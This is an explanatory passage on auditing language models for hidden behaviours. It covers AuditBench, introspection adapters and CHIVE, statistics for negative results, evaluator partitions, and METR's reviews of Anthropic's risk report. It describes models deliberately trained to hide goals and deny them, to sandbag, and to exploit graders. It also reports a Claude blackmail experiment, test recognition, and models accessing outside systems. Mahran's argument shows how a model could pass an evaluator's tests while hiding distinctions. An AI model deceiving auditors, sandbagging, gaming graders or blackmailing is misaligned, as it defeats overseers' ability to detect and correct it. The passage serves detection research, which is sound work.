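Searchers seldom know what kind of secret to look for, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested search methods without giving that information. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each habit using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that gave nothing away or by also penalising confessions. Combining the two planting methods with the two ways of discouraging confession gave four models per habit, or 56 in total.

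The searcher was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After investigating a model, it wrote ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted habit. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools had a second model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. With these, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when the target wrote user messages and 51.6% when it completed prefilled replies. Without the second model, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. It never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

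Tools that use activations helped only on some models. On models trained with documents and imitation, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and imitation, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on models whose training penalised confessions. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent still failed to identify the cheating.

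Some tools also produced false leads. One intervention pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent pursued these false admissions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

The scoring rule doesn't penalize false guesses, so an agent can succeed with one correct guess and nine false ones. Every model also had a planted habit, so the benchmark's percentages estimate only sensitivity, not how often the agent would report a habit in a model that had none.

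### Training a model to describe its own habits

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the *adapter*, that made each version describe its own habit when asked. Researchers can add the same adapter to any other version of that model.

On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% for the best other tool compared. The advantage may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

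It also gave many false reports. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately did badly on tests, which ten other methods had failed to identify reliably. In 33.0% of responses it reported deliberate underperformance of some kind, but it also did so in 15.8% of responses from models with other planted habits. If one model in ten really underperforms on purpose, the chance that a single such report is right is only

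$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.330}{0.1 \times 0.330 + 0.9 \times 0.158} \approx 0.19 .$$

Asking many times and comparing the report rate with other models' rates would help, but false-report rates may differ between models. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the original Llama model, many of its reports described habits from the adapter's training examples.

Another test used a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader. The adapter revealed 16 of the model's 52 related habits, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never revealed the aim behind them. It was also weaker on habits that the model had before the adapter's training began. For two such habits, correct descriptions fell from 22% and 26% of responses to 8% and 10%. The adapter may therefore be less reliable for auditing ordinary models, whose habits nobody added separately.

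### CHIVE: behaviours nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE, the pipeline that found Gemma's error with randomNum, to test search tools on ordinary behaviour. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt and has a language model pick out unexpected behaviours. An agent then investigates each behaviour with 5 to 15 prompt edits. The measured effect of each edit provides the known answer, in place of a planted secret.

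Each investigation yielded up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. The false claims were plausible, because the investigating agent had thought them worth testing. A predictor then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. They could not edit the prompt or the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment.

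The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, with three different models as the predictor.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

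No tool improved on the transcript, and two clearly misled Gemini. Changing the number of tool calls or token positions did not help, and neither did having another model search overnight for better prompts and settings. The result was the same when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

The predictors did use the interpretability tools. In one case, Gemma had to look up what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and it chose the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer. In other cases the descriptions helped, for instance by showing that Gemma was repeating a memorised explanation and ignoring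 the surrounding code.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the overall result to missing information in the tools' outputs. These almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a statement that one caused the other. The autoencoder's descriptions included one for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%), and reading the descriptions at every token raised this only to 1.2%. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001.

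### How far the result applies to real audits

Anthropic uses the same kinds of tools in the audits it reports when it releases new models. In a summary of the CHIVE work, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why these audits may differ from CHIVE. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. A model that writes code to fool a grader may represent what it is doing more clearly than a model does in these simple cases. Auditors also tend to concentrate on unusually specific or surprising readings, and they often ask what a model believed rather than what caused its behaviour.

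The last difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose a tool indicates that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief, which is a causal claim. They advise treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment tests them. Most published audits also lack a comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so it is hard to know how much the tool added.

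Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest explanations for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether language models could do the same from a description alone, using four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause, including the Russian replies from the previous section. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without giving the cause. In every case, each model named the right cause within three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the task easier. Still, a tester should ask a language model for likely causes before crediting a tool with the discovery.

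### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

The same experiments can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B its own transcripts and trained it to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour. They then tested it on planted hints, which the training had not included. When the hint was the user's opinion, the untrained model always answered yes when asked whether removing it would change the answer. The trained model answered yes in 82% of cases where removing the hint would change the answer and 9% of cases where it would not. With hints on multiple-choice questions, the figures were 83% and 53%, so the trained model still gave many false alarms.

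On new behaviours, the trained models predicted the effect of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the two models reversed. The results therefore don't show that the models had learned to base their predictions on their own internal states.

### Why the tools did better on planted secrets

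One possible reason is that planting a secret leaves unusually strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on a single narrow subject. The average difference between their activations on just the first five tokens of unrelated web text revealed the subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An agent that saw these differences scored more than twice as high as agents that could only chat with the model at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times as high on the details.

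Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, where their internal readouts worked unrealistically well on the taboo word. The results above come from models retrained with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material.

Mixing unrelated data into training may not reliably make a planted habit harder to detect. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless habits in small models by several methods, and matched how often the models showed each habit. Mixing in unrelated data made the habit harder for an activation oracle to detect in only two of eight comparisons, and easier in two others. Training a second model on the first one's replies had a much larger effect. The oracle identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these second models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The strongest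 results generally required comparing the model with its version from before training, which the CHIVE predictors didn't have. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing every search method on models made in several different ways.

Strong traces probably explain much of the tools' earlier success, but the contrast with CHIVE is also smaller than it first appears. Tools that use activations already did worse than chat alone on the hardest AuditBench models, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing.

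The transcript may also have contained most of the information the tools could provide. This fits the finding that the weaker clues were redundant, but it can't be the full explanation. Opus misjudged about a quarter of the claims with the transcript alone, so a better source of evidence could have helped. It is unclear how much, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

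The best explanation for the CHIVE results seems to be that the tools show what can be decoded from a model's activations, while CHIVE tests whether they can identify what the model uses. When the secret is the word "gold", a tool that names the content of an activation has given the answer. In the randomNum error, the words "max" and "min" are already visible, and the question is whether they influenced the model. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether activations lack this causal information or current tools fail to extract it. The probes in the previous section could sometimes detect whether a hint had changed an answer, which suggests that activations contain some of it.

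A different kind of model organism could help separate these explanations. Researchers could plant a habit with a trigger, as in the model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, show the searcher the insecure code, and ask only which feature of the prompt caused it. If the tools found planted triggers but still failed on CHIVE's behaviours, the strong traces would be the more likely explanation. If they named the insecure code but not the year, the problem would be that they report content rather than causes.

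## What may be concluded when the tests find nothing

Testing a search method on planted secrets shows how often it misses them. Researchers need this miss rate to interpret a search that finds nothing, because a method that detects 95% of secrets and one that detects 10% can both find nothing. Once they know the miss rate, they can replace "the model does not use X" with a more limited claim about how common X could still be, or how likely the model is to use X anyway.

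### Planted positive controls

A *positive control* is a case where the researcher knows there is something to find. In Katz and colleagues' experiment on monkeys, silencing area MT was the positive control, and without it the lack of an effect from silencing LIP would have meant little.

A control for a language model should go through every step of the real search. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether religion affects a model's loan decisions. They can train some copies of the model to favour applicants of certain religions, mix them with unmodified copies, and have someone who doesn't know which is which run the search on all of them. The share of altered copies that the search flags measures its sensitivity, and the share of unmodified copies it flags approximates its false-positive rate, provided those copies don't already have the bias.

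The planted effects should vary in strength. If the search detects 19 of 20 biases that shift approvals by 10 percentage points but only 6 of 20 that shift them by 3, a negative result is good evidence against a large bias but weak evidence against a small one. This method is more likely to overestimate sensitivity than underestimate it, because planting an effect can leave unusually strong traces. The estimate is also imprecise when few effects are planted. For example, detecting 12 of 20 gives an estimated sensitivity of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%.

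Real cases can also serve as controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside companies' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents, but the scan had left out a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

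Finding all four again is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would detect other kinds of incidents.

### No cases in 300 trials

Suppose a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each trial, and $n$ independent trials produce no cases. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

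$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, called the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 trials, the limit is about 1%.

The upper limit of about $3/n$ on the rate of cases, after $n$ trials without a detection, assumes that the test detects every case. If it detects only a share $S$ of them, the limit rises to about $3/(nS)$. For example, if $S$ is 60%, the limit after 300 trials without a detection is 1.7%.

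The trials must also be independent. If a researcher runs 30 prompts ten times each, and the behaviour depends mainly on the prompt, the sample is closer to 30 trials than to 300, so the limit is nearer 10%.

The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Testing a model on three hundred prompts that give the year as 2023 would not detect that it writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Similarly, Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident because the scan did not include the transcripts that contained it.

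Even a valid limit of 1% can be too high to be useful, because it would allow 10,000 cases in a million conversations. To lower the limit to one in a million, a researcher would need three million trials without a case. For rare behaviours, looking for inputs that might cause them is usually more practical than continuing to sample ordinary ones.

### Updating on a negative result

A researcher may instead want to know how likely it is that the model uses a piece of information at all. This requires a *prior*, the probability before the test, which might come from how often similar models have turned out to use similar information. Suppose the prior is 20%, the test's sensitivity is 60% and its false-positive rate is 5%. After a negative result, Bayes' theorem gives

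$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.08}{0.84} \approx 9.5\%.$$

In 1,000 such investigations, the model would use the information in 200, and the test would miss 80 of these. It would correctly give a negative result in 760 of the other 800. So 80 of the 840 negative results would be wrong. After a positive result, the probability that the model uses the information would have been 75%, up from 20%.

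A second, independent test with the same error rates would miss 32 of the remaining 80 cases and give a negative result in 722 of the 760. Two negative results therefore lower the probability to $32/754$, or about 4%. Getting below 1% would take four negative results.

Independence here means that the second test detects 60% of the cases that the first one missed. If the second test misses every case that the first one missed, as two linear probes for an XOR property would, all 80 remain undetected and the probability stays at 9.5%. If it detects 30% of them, the probability falls to 7%. Researchers can measure the overlap by running both tests on the same planted cases and counting how many of the first test's misses the second one detects. A new tool may add little, as in the CHIVE experiments, where tools that read activations did not improve on the transcript.

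These percentages depend on the prior and on the estimate of the test's sensitivity. If the 60% sensitivity came from detecting 12 of 20 controls, the probability after one negative result could be from about 5% to 14%. Someone with a prior of 50% would still be at 30% after that result. Publishing a test's sensitivity and false-positive rate is therefore more useful than publishing a single final probability, because readers can then apply their own priors.

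### Distinctions that a test cannot make

A test with an average sensitivity of 60% can still miss every case of a certain type. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) set out a theory of which cases these are. Mahran groups together the inputs that an evaluator (a person or a program) cannot tell apart, and calls the full set of groups the evaluator's *partition*. The model being tested also has a partition.

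For example, an evaluator might separate four items (a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square) only by colour, which gives a partition with two groups, red and blue. In what Mahran calls the *echo test*, the evaluator sends the model an item and accepts any reply that the evaluator cannot tell apart from that item. The table shows possible replies from three models.

| Item sent | Model that separates colour and shape | Model that separates only colour | Model that separates only shape |
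|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Red circle | Red circle | Red circle |
| Red square | Red circle | Red circle | Red square |
| Blue circle | Blue circle | Blue circle | Red circle (fails) |
| Blue square | Blue circle | Blue circle | Red square (fails) |

The first two models give identical replies and pass every time, although only the second ignores shape. If the first model had answered "red square" to the red square, the evaluator would not have noticed the difference. So this evaluator can't certify that a model ignores shape. Similarly, a researcher who records only whether a model approves each loan could miss that it writes ruder letters to some applicants.

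The general result follows from the same reasoning. Write $P_A(s)$ for what the evaluator perceives of an input $s$, and $P_B(s)$ for what the model perceives. If the model separates every pair of inputs that the evaluator separates, there is a function $h$ for which

$$P_A(s) = h\big(P_B(s)\big).$$

The model could therefore identify which of the evaluator's groups an input belongs to and base its reply on that alone. In principle, it could pass any test this evaluator can grade, as long as every input has an acceptable reply. But if the model cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, it must reply to both in the same way. It will fail on at least one if no reply is acceptable for both, as in the echo test.

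Mahran calls this a *one-sided bound*. Passing the test on every input shows that the model makes at least the distinctions the evaluator makes, but it can't show that the model makes no others. A failure shows that the model lacks a distinction only if the model was trying to pass and knew what the evaluator would accept. Harder questions don't remove this limit if the same evaluator grades them. An evaluator who could also see shape would reject the first model's replies to squares, but couldn't tell from those replies whether the model couldn't distinguish shapes or just didn't do so when replying.

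The bound also applies to probes. If a probe gives different outputs for two inputs, the model's activations must differ, but they may also differ when the outputs are the same. In the first section's example, a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ gives the same output for the activations $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, although the model answers yes to one and no to the other. A probe can prove that a distinction is absent from an activation only if its output preserves all the information in that activation, and even then the distinction could be present at another layer or position.

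Under Mahran's theory, another test helps exactly when it separates a pair of inputs that no existing test separates. The four items form six pairs, and the evaluator who sees colour separates four of them. A second evaluator who sees only colour adds nothing, but one who sees only shape separates the other two. For the same reason, Mahran argues that asking a model to explain itself in text it already controls does not add an independent source, but a log the model can't write to does.

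### What the theory assumes

Mahran's main results assume that a model always gives the same reply to the same input and that the evaluator tests every input. Neither assumption is realistic for a language model. Random replies are the smaller problem. A model that cannot separate two inputs has at most a one in four chance of passing on both by luck, and less than a one in a million chance if the evaluator tests each input ten times. Testing every input is impossible, and the theory doesn't estimate how many inputs an evaluator would need to try. It also leaves out the benefit of averaging several noisy judgements from the same evaluator.

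The proof shows only that a model could behave as if it lacked a distinction, not that any model would do so or could work out how. Negative results therefore still have some value, even though they cannot certify absence. In the Bayesian example, the probability fell from 20% to 4%. Someone who thinks a model is very unlikely to hold back can treat its failures as good evidence of its limits, but that assumption needs its own support.

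The assumption that most limits the theory is that anything a model can copy counts as something it perceives. A language model that can repeat its prompt word for word distinguishes every prompt from every other, however little it understands. It would pass any echo test, and the half of the theory about detecting missing distinctions would hardly apply to it. The theory also can't distinguish a model that uses an applicant's religion from one that could merely repeat the word. Mahran accepts that making a distinction is necessary for a task but not sufficient. The warning about negative results and the rule for choosing another test are therefore the most useful parts for someone testing a language model.

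### Behavioural and internal evidence

Tests that read activations can distinguish between inputs that produce the same behaviour, so these tests are worth adding under Mahran's rule. The weight their results should carry is disputed.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose an internal tool indicates that an action will have terrible consequences and is probably no accident, but nobody can understand how the harm would come about, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that this would persuade people, even if the tool had strong theoretical and experimental support. It sees more value in using internal tools to find an input that makes the model visibly misbehave, or to help interpret bad behaviour people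 have already seen. It also accepts internal evidence that predicts behaviour well.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that a probe trained on sentences labelled true or false can't show whether a model believes a claim or only accepts it. Accepting a claim means acting on it for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept that a client is innocent. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what the model does. Friedman and Duede would keep internal tools but combine them with demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts.

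Others give more weight to internal evidence. Friedman and Duede quote the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, who argue that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for humans, while researchers have "perfect internal access" to the models. Researchers can read every number in a model without knowing what the numbers mean, as the misses in earlier sections show. But internal tools can detect a state that a model doesn't mention and that hasn't yet affected its behaviour.

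In the blackmail experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the 180 unaltered runs included a blackmail attempt, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 1.7%. The rate rose to 7%, however, when researchers deleted the directions for words such as "fictional", so that limit probably applied only to situations the model recognised as tests. A behavioural test alone would not have revealed this, but the evidence was still a change in behaviour, so it also meets Redwood Research's standard.

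An internal reading is harder to interpret when no behaviour confirms it. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that probes for deception only postpone the work of understanding the model. A researcher can train a probe on a few examples without knowing how the model deceives, but can't check whether it works without knowing which outputs are really deceptive, and the text alone is often not enough to tell. Without confirmed cases of deception, nobody can measure the probe's sensitivity, which the arithmetic above uses. Models trained to deceive can supply such cases, but unplanned deception might look different inside the model.

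A claim that a model uses some information should rest mainly on behavioural evidence, because an intervention can test it. A claim that the model does not use the information is better supported by both probes and behavioural tests, provided each has detected planted cases that the other missed. If a deception probe's sensitivity is unknown, a negative result provides very little evidence that the model is not being deceptive.

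### METR's review of a claim of absence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a claim of this kind about the company's own models, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". A model is *misaligned* if it has aims or habits its developers did not want, and the misalignment is *pervasive* if it is general rather than limited to particular contexts. The report bases the claim on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of their alignment. Anthropic rates misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

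The overall claim is stronger than any single piece of evidence for it, so it depends on those pieces being at least partly independent. Anthropic lists reasons the argument might fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If earlier models also recognised tests, experience with them and the new assessment could miss the same problems, and the new assessment would add less evidence than it appears to.

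METR reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

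METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but warned that the evaluations might not detect misaligned reasoning. In March 2026, reviewing a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) noted misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed and inferred that there was probably more. This inference is sensible because a known miss is direct evidence that the assessment's sensitivity is below 100%. METR also counted several weeks of public use without a major incident as evidence of low risk. Public use covers far more varied inputs than any test, but it can only reveal incidents that someone notices.

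Relying on limited capabilities is reasonable, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its aims. But this requires showing that the model lacks those capabilities, which is also a claim of absence. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in June and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It judged from past trends, the model's mistakes and some information from Anthropic that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. By Mahran's argument, the mistakes are evidence of a limit only if the model was trying to succeed. Anthropic's report separately claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The case from limited capabilities also weakens as models improve, so the argument then depends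 more on the tests that METR found inadequate.
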